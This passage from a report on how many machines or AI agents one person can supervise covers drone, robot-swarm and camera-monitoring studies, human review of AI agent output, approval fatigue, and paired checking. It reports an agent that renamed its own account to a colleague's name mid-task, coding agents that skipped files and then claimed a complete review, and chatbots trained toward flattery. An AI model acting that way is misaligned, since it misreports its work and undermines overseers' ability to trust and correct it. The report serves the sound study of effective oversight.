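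The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. On their scale of 0 to 100, overload starts at 60. Average workload was 28.5 with 27 drones, 29.4 with 31 and 29.2 with 76. In the large trial, the simulator produced about 90 drones in one week and about 62 in the other, for reasons the researchers could not find, but workload hardly differed between the weeks.

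The researchers also used a standard modelling tool to predict the workload for fleets of these sizes. They replaced its usual assumption that every extra drone adds the same load with the assumption that each adds less than the last. The model still predicted an average of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, which would have put everyone in overload, but nobody came close to that. A calculation that adds load for every machine can be badly wrong when the monitor does not have to attend to every machine.

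Wing's pilots make hardly any decisions about individual drones, because software assigns the orders and flies the routes. In the trials, the pilot's main choice was whether to pause all launches. Roughly half of the pilots' eye fixations were on a map of crewed air traffic, and about a fifth were on the display of Wing's own drones. Looking for a low-flying helicopter is much the same job whether there are 30 drones underneath it or 76.

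Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding aircraft harms a pilot's performance. I think this goes too far.

The experiment held the urgent events constant, which makes it a good test of span alone. It found very little sign that the number of drones matters when each one needs almost nothing from the pilot. The only workload increase that the researchers linked to fleet size was statistically reliable but small, and came mostly in the later minutes of the period with two crewed aircraft. In practice, though, a company that triples its fleet usually covers more ground or flies more often, and so meets more helicopters and storms. The researchers varied the number of drones and launch sites in this first phase because they expected both to have little effect. In a second phase, they plan to vary the size and geographical diversity of the area, where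 an effect seems much more likely.

The order of the trials also favoured the larger fleet, because all six pilots flew it second, after they had practised the task and knew what kinds of event to expect. They rated their workload lower with 76 drones than with 30, which must be mostly due to practice.

The pilots' monitoring was also not as good as their scores suggest. The researchers tested situation awareness by asking questions during the trials, and the pilots answered 93 percent correctly with the smaller fleets and 96 percent with the larger. Most of the questions had easy answers. In quiet periods, a pilot who was asked to pick out the most erratic aircraft could name any on the display. The correct answer was always no when pilots were asked whether they expected to change the system's status or operability in the next few minutes. A pilot who noticed none of the unusual events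 could still have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions correctly, or 78 percent.

The weather change was a better test because the pilots had to act on it. The researchers had told most of them roughly when to expect an update. In the first trial, four of the six had still not paused operations correctly when a question came about two minutes after the weather turned, and three had not done so by the next question, more than three minutes later. With the larger fleet, only one pilot appears to have been late. The improvement seems more likely to have come from practice than from having more drones, but the early failures happened with only about 30 drones and an estimated workload well below overload. Workload was occasionally low enough for the researchers to class it as underload. Inattention may therefore be a bigger danger than overload in this kind of operation.

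### A swarm with one commander

Tests with physical robots produced similar evidence. In the 2021 final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the American defence department's research agency, DARPA, single commanders directed swarms of air and ground robots at a military training site. Julie Adams, who later led the Wing study, and her colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from body sensors. Only about 3 percent of the estimates were in the overload range, and the researchers concluded that the number of robots mattered less than people had expected.

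The commanders ordered tactics for whole groups of robots and left the rest, including the driving, to software, as did the user who controlled 174 vehicles with a system from the same programme. Each interaction applied to many robots, so total interaction time depended on the number of tactics ordered.

This is good evidence against any rule that sets a fixed maximum number of robots per person. It is much weaker evidence of how many errors such a commander would catch. A person who misses an error doesn't have to fix it, so a low workload can accompany poor detection. Measuring detection would require a separate test in which experimenters secretly made a few robots misbehave and counted how often the commander noticed.

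An average can also hide short crises. In a three-hour mission, 3 percent is about five and a half minutes. Those minutes may not matter if they are scattered, but if they come together because the commander has lost contact with several groups, they may be when an error does the most harm.

### Camera screens

Security guards who watch camera screens rarely give the machines orders, so their work is closer to pure monitoring than that of swarm commanders. In a British experiment that Wallace and colleagues reported in 1997, people looked for targets on different numbers of screens. The detection rates usually quoted are 85 percent with one screen, 74 percent with four, 58 percent with six and 53 percent with nine.

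Detection fell much less than it would have if the viewers had simply divided their attention. If they could see a target only while looking straight at its screen, going from one screen to nine might cut the detection rate to about a ninth. But targets that stay visible for a while give viewers several chances to see them, and movement on a neighbouring screen can attract a glance.

If every screen shows one target, a viewer with one screen catches 0.85 targets on average and misses 0.15, while a viewer with nine screens catches about 4.8 and misses 4.2, nearly half. Adding screens therefore looks efficient to an employer who counts incidents caught per guard. But that gain doesn't justify adding screens if the employer has promised to catch most incidents on every screen.

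### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have published some ratios of remote staff to cars, but these are staffing figures that the companies have not publicly tested against a measured hit rate. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time and that Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

As a rough check, basic fan-out is 50 if a car needs help 2 percent of the time, and 25 at 4 percent. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time has a utilisation of 30 percent. With 20 cars at 4 percent, utilisation is 80 percent. Cruise's ratio therefore put utilisation anywhere from well below to somewhat above the 70 percent often used as a warning level. Vogt added that the cars often resolved the problem before the assistant did anything, so real utilisation was probably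 lower.

In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. For those agents to stay below 70 percent utilisation, each car could occupy an agent for at most 1.6 percent of the time, or about one minute in every hour. That seems plausible for a mature system, especially as some of the cars will be parked or charging. However, Waymo's agents answer questions from cars that ask for help and do not watch the cars for errors, so 43 is not a span in the same sense as the technician's 48 patients, and it cannot be used to judge how many errors the cars fail to report.

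The ratio also describes an average day. Waymo said that requests bunched together during the San Francisco power cut. If one agent received 43 one-minute requests at once, the last car would wait 42 minutes. A low ratio also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the school bus incident in Austin showed.

### Why no ratio transfers from one job to another

The ratios in these studies depend on the conditions under which they were measured. The Wing pilots could supervise 76 drones because they rarely had to deal with any one of them, while ScanEagle operators had trouble with far fewer because several drones had emergencies at once. Neither study can therefore confirm or refute a general claim that one person can supervise N drones.

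The deadline matters as much as the workload, so a monitor with the same span and reaction time could be safe in one job and unsafe in another. A 15-second delay would make a telemetry technician miss the 20-second goal in most cases. A NASA pilot with 55 seconds' warning could usually tolerate that delay, and a delivery drone circling over an empty field could wait much longer.

Suppose a company wants to apply NASA's result to its own survey drones (the company's figures are invented). NASA's pilots handled six conflicts in 40 minutes, or nine an hour. Each of the company's drones meets a conflict once every two hours, so 18 drones would also produce nine an hour. That doesn't show that one pilot can handle 18 drones, because NASA's pilots never had more than five aircraft, and with five they were already leaving finished ones to circle for three and a half extra minutes. Matching the conflict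 rate also accounts only for alerts, not for unannounced events, which increase with every drone.

Comparison with a published study is safer for rejecting a planned span than for approving one. If the study had fewer urgent events, longer deadlines and fresher people than the planned operation, and its participants still struggled, the planned span is almost certainly too large. If they coped, the span remains unproven until the company has tested its own staff. None of the sessions in these studies lasted longer than four hours and most lasted an hour or less, so even a close match does not show how operators would perform at the end of a night shift.

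The table gives the spans that researchers have measured and what grew with them.

| Study and setting | Span tested | Measure | Result | Part of scale that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segall and colleagues, simulated heart monitoring | 16 to 48 patients | Time to report a cardiac arrest | Slower as load grew; late responses most frequent at 48 | Patients and their routine events; one cardiac arrest per session |
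| McGuire and Monarrez, simulated ScanEagle drones | 1 to 4 drones | Airspace violations and other errors | Five of six operators violated airspace with more than one | Drones and emergencies together |
| Rorie and colleagues, simulated large drones | 1, 3 or 5 drones | Response to traffic alerts; excess circling time | 12 to 15 seconds; 16 to 211 seconds | Drones and their missions; traffic conflicts constant at six |
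| Adams and colleagues, simulated delivery drones | About 27, 31 or 76 drones in flight on average | Estimated workload; answers to awareness questions | No rise in average workload; 93 to 96 percent correct | Drones and launch sites; urgent events constant |
| DARPA field exercise, robot swarms | Large swarms with one commander | Estimated workload | About 3 percent of estimates in overload | No controlled comparison |
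| Wallace and colleagues, camera screens | 1 to 9 screens | Share of targets detected | 85 percent with one screen, 53 percent with nine | Screens |

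## Judging human review of AI output and AI agents at volume

A telemetry technician can usually recognise a cardiac arrest within seconds, but someone overseeing an AI agent has to read text, code or a list of commands to spot a problem. Wrong output is often as fluent as right output, and whether a step is correct may depend on something that happened 30 steps earlier. How many agents one person can oversee therefore depends on how much they can read and check, so whoever staffs the review has to decide what reviewers should read.

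### Following a chain of steps

An agent works in a loop, picking a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a web browser or command line, and reading the result before picking the next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer may have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other agents, and its output. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the job finished and approves steps while doing other work. In the 1993 flight simulation, people stopped catching the automation's failures when they had other tasks to do.

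A recorded run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge a chain of agent actions. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer approving each step would have seen requests to open a settings page, edit a name and send a message. None of these looks alarming unless the reviewer remembers the task and checks the recipient.

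Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by several such systems. The original fault typically entered about 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a patient reader could have caught many of these errors early. But an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs. A reviewer who stopped the agent at every such sign might raise many false alarms.

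A reviewer who gets 100 approval requests an hour has 36 seconds to read each, with no breaks and no other duties. At 240 words a minute, that is enough for about 144 words, with no time left to think about them. If a proper check means reading 500 words, it takes about two minutes, and the reviewer can do about 29 an hour. The other 71 wait or go through unread. A developer who spends half of each hour on other work has 18 seconds per request.

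Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent made one request an hour, approving every request in 36 seconds would take about 300 people working continuously, and checking each one for two minutes would take about 1,000.

### Missing errors in plausible work

People miss many errors in an agent's work even when they have longer than 36 seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed just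 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent.

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. A manager would learn little from asking reviewers whether they are sure, but might learn a bit more from asking how carefully they looked compared with usual.

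Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on repairs, so the difference overstates how long it takes to find a defect. Even the tasks where they missed the defect took, on average, nearly ten times as long as the 36 seconds in the example, although that time included instructing the agent.

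Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's point that a monitor has to know the work, and it suggests that hiring people for their familiarity with AI tools is a poor substitute for hiring people with that knowledge. Hit rates would probably be lower in everyday work, because four of the six tasks contained an error and people miss more when errors are rare.

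The experiment provides no evidence that fatigue reduced detection. Detection rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. The rise is an encouraging sign for feedback, but learning would have hidden any effect of fatigue. The researchers did not vary the workload.

The researchers looked at whether a visible failure makes people more alert. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that a single success makes reviewers less alert again, because only six people contributed to the second figure. Participants also resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Fading alertness might bring people back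 to that level, but it does not explain why they would fall so far below it. Chance and differences between the tasks probably account for some of the gap.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After hundreds of harmless requests, users may pay less attention to each one, a problem called approval fatigue. It resembles the learned carelessness of people who monitor reliable machines. However, the user still presses a button each time, so the log shows a human decision for every action.

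Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 percent of permission requests. That figure doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because it doesn't show which requests they refuse. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused only those ten would approve 99 percent. Users who approved 93 percent would refuse 70, which might include all ten harmful requests and 60 others they didn't want, or might all be harmless.

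Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or whether review time fails to rise when the agent's work gets more complex. Either would be a reason for concern, though people also get faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the window open while they look at something else.

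Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

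That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. People still using a tool after 750 sessions are also likely to be those it has worked well for. Neither measure counts the errors that got through. The figures do show that many experienced users stop approving each step and rely on interrupting the agent instead.

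### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument is roughly that people who delegate work to agents practise it less, so their skill fades. They also get less practice at weighing evidence and come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passed its tests. Both changes make them worse at judging the agent's work. In this account, developers then treat quick approvals as signs of success and train new agents on them, which rewards output that a tired person will approve. The next generation of agents is therefore harder to oversee, and the cycle repeats.

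The evidence for these steps varies a good deal. The best cited measurement of fading skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of patients before the introduction and 22 percent afterwards. Reviewers of AI output also need to be able to spot problems. But the study compared results before and after the introduction without random assignment, and the doctors were using an aid that highlights parts of an image, which is quite unlike supervising an agent.

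Another measurement, brain recordings of people writing essays, found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used a chatbot. The recordings were made while a machine did part of the writing, so they do not show that these people had lost an ability. Experiments in which people accept wrong AI advice are also solid, but they measure over-reliance at one moment and provide little evidence of whether it grows.

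Other parts of the case rest on self-report. A software developer calls approving an agent's steps "stultifying", and a doctor describes giving up an AI note-taker. Such accounts help show what the work feels like, but people bored by a job are more likely to write about it than people who aren't.

Most of the remaining support is by analogy with older automation, and includes Bainbridge's paper and experiments on loss of situation awareness. For approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues cite four sources: Anthropic's post, a working paper on ways to attack agents, an anonymous website about coding patterns, and a 2013 experiment on bored drone operators. None of the four tested whether people approve an agent's requests less carefully as a session goes on. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and support it with studies of chatbots that learned to flatter their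 users.

The programming experiment shows directly that reviewers of agents miss a great deal, but the claim that reviewing makes them progressively worse is still mostly a prediction, though a reasonable one. Military planners have a similar gap in their evidence. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that agents give operators less time to intervene and add to the work of supervising. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not address how to show that an operator can really supervise such a system, because that requires experiments with people.

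One objection is that users will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The improvement between rounds in the programming experiment suggests that people can adapt when they find out what they missed, but in ordinary work they often don't find out. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them closely. Explanations also give users more to read.

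Workers whose jobs require a lot of AI oversight report modestly more fatigue than those whose jobs require little. In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group reported in Harvard Business Review on a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported about 12 percent more mental fatigue, 14 percent more mental effort and 19 percent more information overload than those whose work with AI required little. The workers rated themselves at a single point in time, and employers may give the most AI to people whose jobs were already demanding. The survey also does not show whether the tired workers caught fewer errors.

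### What a given reliability costs in review

The usual way to cut down the reading is to send people only the cases that the AI system is unsure about. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review this would take for 16 AI systems. Each system answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence would go to a clinician and the rest would stand. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

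reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer success

The researchers chose each system's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95 percent confident that its reliability was at least 76 percent. In the table, accuracy without review comes from the first half of the cases and the other figures from the second.

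| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lowest reviewer success that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its stated confidence is a worse guide to its errors. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for a randomly drawn right answer than for a randomly drawn wrong one about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for GPT-5.4 and 50 percent for guessing. A company that picks an agent by accuracy alone could hire many more reviewers than it needed.

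Wang and colleagues describe the same comparison as two systems reaching "the same 76% reliability target". Both systems ended up above 76 percent, and the one with less review did better. The last two rows of the table also show that ranking systems at a single target can mislead. Qwen's confidence is a better guide to its errors than MiniMax's, yet Qwen needs almost twice as much review. Many of Qwen's answers share the same stated confidence, so any change to the threshold moves many cases into or out of review at once. The nearest threshold that met the target sent far more cases to review than necessary.

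A bigger limitation is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of their cases right, whichever cases they received. But the cases an AI system is unsure about may well be hard for people too, and a reviewer late in a shift may do worse than a fresh one. The last column shows that if reviewers got 75 percent right, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. A manager therefore needs to measure reviewers' accuracy before relying on a review share like 39 percent.

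### Every action, a sample or only the exceptions

Reviewing every action sounds safest, but it spreads the same reading time more thinly. Take the reviewer with 100 actions an hour, and suppose that they recognise 30 percent of errors in 36 seconds and 80 percent in three minutes (invented figures). The choice of what to read then has a large effect:

| What the reviewer reads | Time for each | Share of all errors caught |
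|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 36 seconds | 30% |
| 20 chosen at random | 3 minutes | 16% |
| 20 flagged as doubtful, which contain 70 percent of the errors | 3 minutes | 56% |

Flagging catches the most errors here because it directs the long checks to actions where errors are more common. If the flagged actions contained fewer than 37.5 percent of the errors, reading everything would catch more. The random sample catches the fewest, but a small one is still worth adding to flagging because it keeps the estimate of the agent's error rate up to date and includes errors that flagging misses.

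Exception review fails when the agent is confidently wrong. The clinical figures imply that, of every 100 answers from Sonnet 5, about 70 would be accepted without review, and 11 of those would be wrong. If reviewers got 90 percent of the other 30 right, three more errors would remain. Nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors would therefore be in answers no human had seen, where better reviewers could not catch them.

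Reviewing all 100 answers would leave ten errors, compared with 14 if only the doubtful 30 were reviewed, but it would take more than three times the work. This assumes that reviewers' success rate stays at 90 percent. If the extra volume pulled it below about 86 percent, reviewing everything would leave more errors. Reviewing only the doubtful answers also has a psychological advantage. About half of them would be wrong, so reviewers would have good reason to look carefully, whereas someone who reviews everything would find errors only about a quarter of the time.

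Reviewing finished work instead of each step also reduces the reviewer's workload, since one request might replace 20. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, because related actions are easier to judge side by side. Reviewing finished work is probably the better use of a person's time when the work can be undone and has a clear standard of success.

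But a result can look fine even when the agent took bad steps to reach it. Someone who checked the result of the run in the simulated company would have found that no server was running, but could easily have missed the renamed account. If the agent had got its answer and started the server, the reviewer would have had even less reason to look further. Reviewing outcomes also comes too late to stop a payment, a deletion or a message. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

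One compromise is to require approval only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and to review the rest in batches. Requests might then be rare enough for people to read them. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and few people would think to include renaming an account.

Reviewers of finished work should also be wary of the agent's own summary. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nolan Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were asked to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Reading a summary is much quicker than reading a log, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss any skipped files it doesn't mention.

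### Adjusting review to the reviewer's capacity

These methods choose what to review based on the machine's output, and treat the reviewer as equally capable all day. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose to account for changes in the reviewer's capacity when people review cyber-security alerts. In their example, a submarine sailor watches a display for a network of nearly a thousand computers and devices while handling other combat duties. AI software investigates each anomaly and writes out its reasoning for the sailor to check. Many alerts come from harmless faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore the display.

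Body sensors are awkward on a working submarine, so Conklin and colleagues would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already records. Their rules rate workload as high if a torpedo is in the water, or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. They rate it as low when the submarine is running deep and tracking few vessels. They would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to attack, which rises when its communications are active.

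The software would then choose one of four treatments for each alert: handle it automatically and keep a record, show the sailor the riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a full check, or pass it to specialists on shore if there is a connection. It would let fewer low-value alerts through when the sailor is busy and lower the threshold for escalation when exposure is high. To limit over-reliance, the designers would keep every automatically handled case for later audit and send some cases to the sailor regardless of the rules.

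Nobody has tested whether this works. The central claim is that the vessel's data can predict how well people review. Conklin and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that the thresholds still need calibration. It seems likely to hold for emergencies, since a crew evading a torpedo will have no attention to spare for reviewing routine software matters.

It seems less likely to hold for fatigue, because the rules measure how much is going on around the sailor and don't include sleep, the time of day or the time already spent on watch. Deep running at four in the morning would count as low load, so the software would send more reasoning to check to someone who may be struggling to stay awake. A company that adapted the idea for its analysts could add shift times and hours worked, which it already records, but it would still have to compare the estimate with the errors its analysts miss.

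## Deciding whether two people should check the same thing

When one checker is unreliable, people often add a second. Pilots watch an autopilot in pairs, nurses recalculate each other's drug doses, and two radiologists often read the same mammogram. These are forms of redundant checking, in which two or more people check the same thing, at once or in turn. The second check can double the labour, so a manager needs to know how many extra errors it will catch.

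### Why two checkers rarely catch 91 percent

Suppose each checker catches 70 percent of errors. If two work independently, an error gets past both 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair catches 91 percent. A third checker would raise this to 97.3 percent. Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, gives these figures but notes that people who share a job are rarely independent.

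One problem is that people tend to miss the same errors. Some errors are hard for anyone to see, and colleagues often share the same training, displays and mistaken assumptions. If m is each person's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The two people miss errors independently when r is 0 and always miss the same ones when r is 1. If r is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration, not a measured one), both people miss the same 19.5 percent of errors, and the pair catches the other 80.5 percent. The second person finds only 35 percent of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 70 percent when r is 0.

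Getting tired at the same time has a similar effect. Suppose two people each catch 90 percent of errors in the first half of a shift and 50 percent in the second, again an average of 70 percent. If they start together, the pair catches 99 percent in the first half and 75 percent in the second, or 87 percent overall. If one person's good half coincides with the other's bad half, the pair catches 95 percent throughout. The English breast-screening trial that reversed the second reader's order was based on the same idea but found no benefit.

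The other problem is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. If sharing the work cuts each person's hit rate by a quarter, from 70 to 52.5 percent, the results are:

| | Each person's hit rate | r | Pair's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 70% | 0 | 91% |
| Full effort, correlated misses | 70% | 0.5 (assumed) | 80.5% |
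| Less effort, independent misses | 52.5% | 0 | 77% |
| Less effort, correlated misses | 52.5% | 0.5 (assumed) | 65% |

In the last row, two people catch less than one person would alone. The second checker becomes useless once each person's hit rate falls by 35 percent if misses are independent, or by 17 percent if r is 0.5.

### Settling disagreements

These figures assume that an error counts as caught if either person reports it. The false alarms add up too. If each person also flags 5 percent of correct cases, the pair's results depend on what happens when they disagree (assuming independence):

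| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 70% | 5% |
| Act if either person reports an error | 91% | 9.8% |
| Act only if both report it | 49% | 0.3% |
| A third person decides when the two disagree | 78% | 0.7% |

Requiring both people to agree catches fewer errors than having one person check, so it suits work where a false alarm does more harm than a miss. In the table, having a third person review only the disputed cases improves both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. But the table's figures are based on the third person recognising 70 percent of the disputed errors, which are likely to be harder than average. If the third person recognises only half of them, the hit rate drops back to 70 percent, the same as for one person.

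### Two people watching at once

Experiments with people who monitor automation together have been discouraging. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues compared two-person crews of students with students working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to announce, and to follow automated instructions that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow such instructions, but did not reduce the number of problems they missed. The researchers did not measure how much each person monitored, so crew members may have made less effort because they shared the task, or they may have missed the same things.

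*Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional aircrews in a cockpit setting and found that automation bias persisted in crews. Neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had an effect.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded people's checks directly. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to exchange coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed and controlled a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and they had only a few seconds to start each check.

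Some participants worked alone on all three tasks. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and the experimenters told them that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 cases, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs checked 125 cases between them, counting each case that at least one member checked, which was not reliably more than one person checked alone.

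The second person may still have helped. One person left 32 cases unchecked on average and a pair left 19, which is 40 percent fewer, and an experiment with 36 participants could easily miss a real difference of that size. The trend over time is more worrying, because people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clear in the first eight minutes and then mostly disappeared. A manager who tried paired monitoring for ten minutes could therefore see a much better result than the same pair would produce over a shift.

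The automation never made an error during the experiment, so these results measure how often people checked, not whether they would catch errors. Two people who each check 59 percent of cases at random would together cover about 119 cases, slightly fewer than the 125 observed, so overlap was not a problem for the pair. Missed errors may overlap more than skipped checks do, because people can skip any case, but a subtle error is hard for everyone to spot.

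Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with similar tasks, this time with real automation failures to find. People who worked with a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

If two people each lose a quarter of their hit rate but miss errors independently, the pair still catches more errors than one person working alone, unless that person would have caught about 89 percent or more. So that result means that either the people working alone were very good or the partners' misses overlapped, unless chance hid a small advantage for the pairs.

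### Individual feedback

The problem disappeared in the 2018 experiments when participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so the pair as a whole did better than one person. An earlier study by Manzey and colleagues, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), had a similar result. Participants with a partner checked less than people working alone, unless they knew that the experimenters would track their individual performance and tell them about it.

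Expecting feedback was enough, since the feedback itself came only after the session. This fits the usual explanation of social loafing, that people try harder when others can identify and judge their contribution. A workplace would have to maintain that expectation for months, though, and staff who never received the promised feedback would presumably stop expecting it.

Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to reduce their errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only when they reanalysed the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

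An employer can give individual feedback only if it knows what each person checked and missed, but many logs record only that "the team" approved an action. Two people overseeing an AI agent should therefore record separate judgements rather than share an approval button, which would make both of them responsible without showing what either one did.

### One person after the other

Pairs have done better when one person checks after the other. According to Cymek, two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) used a similar chemical plant, where participants checked product quality alongside two other tasks. In one experiment, the second person could not see the first person's verdicts (a blinded check), and neither person loafed. In the other, the second person could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner and checked much less, without working any harder on the other tasks. In both experiments,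 pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

The 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. They could see part of an image clearly only by moving a small sharpening window over it with the mouse, which let the software record how much of each image they had examined. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, to mimic the rarity of real cancers. A coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure.

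In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. People in all three positions spent about the same time on each image. Those working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while first and second inspectors found 50 and 46 percent, differences that could be due to chance. Pairs found 71 percent between them. They averaged 3.0 false alarms over the whole set, compared with 1.6 for one person, an increase too small to explain the extra hits. Dividing the false alarms by the 288 images without a target gives a d′ of about 2.3 for one person and about 2.9 for a pair.

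These results also allow a rough estimate of r. If the first inspectors had found 50 percent and the second inspectors 46 percent independently, together they would have found about 73 percent. They actually found 71 percent, which implies that r was only about 0.07. This low value is encouraging, but the software placed the letters at random, so the test would not have exposed a misunderstanding that both inspectors shared. For two engineers who both misread a safety rule, r would probably be much higher.

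The pair also spent about twice as long on each image as one person did, 15.3 seconds compared with 8. One person with twice the time might have found many of the same extra targets. The experiment did not test this, but a manager should try giving one checker more time before paying for a second.

### Letting the second person see the first one's marks

In the other 2024 experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw red squares around targets that their partner had supposedly found. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the images and absent for the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted.

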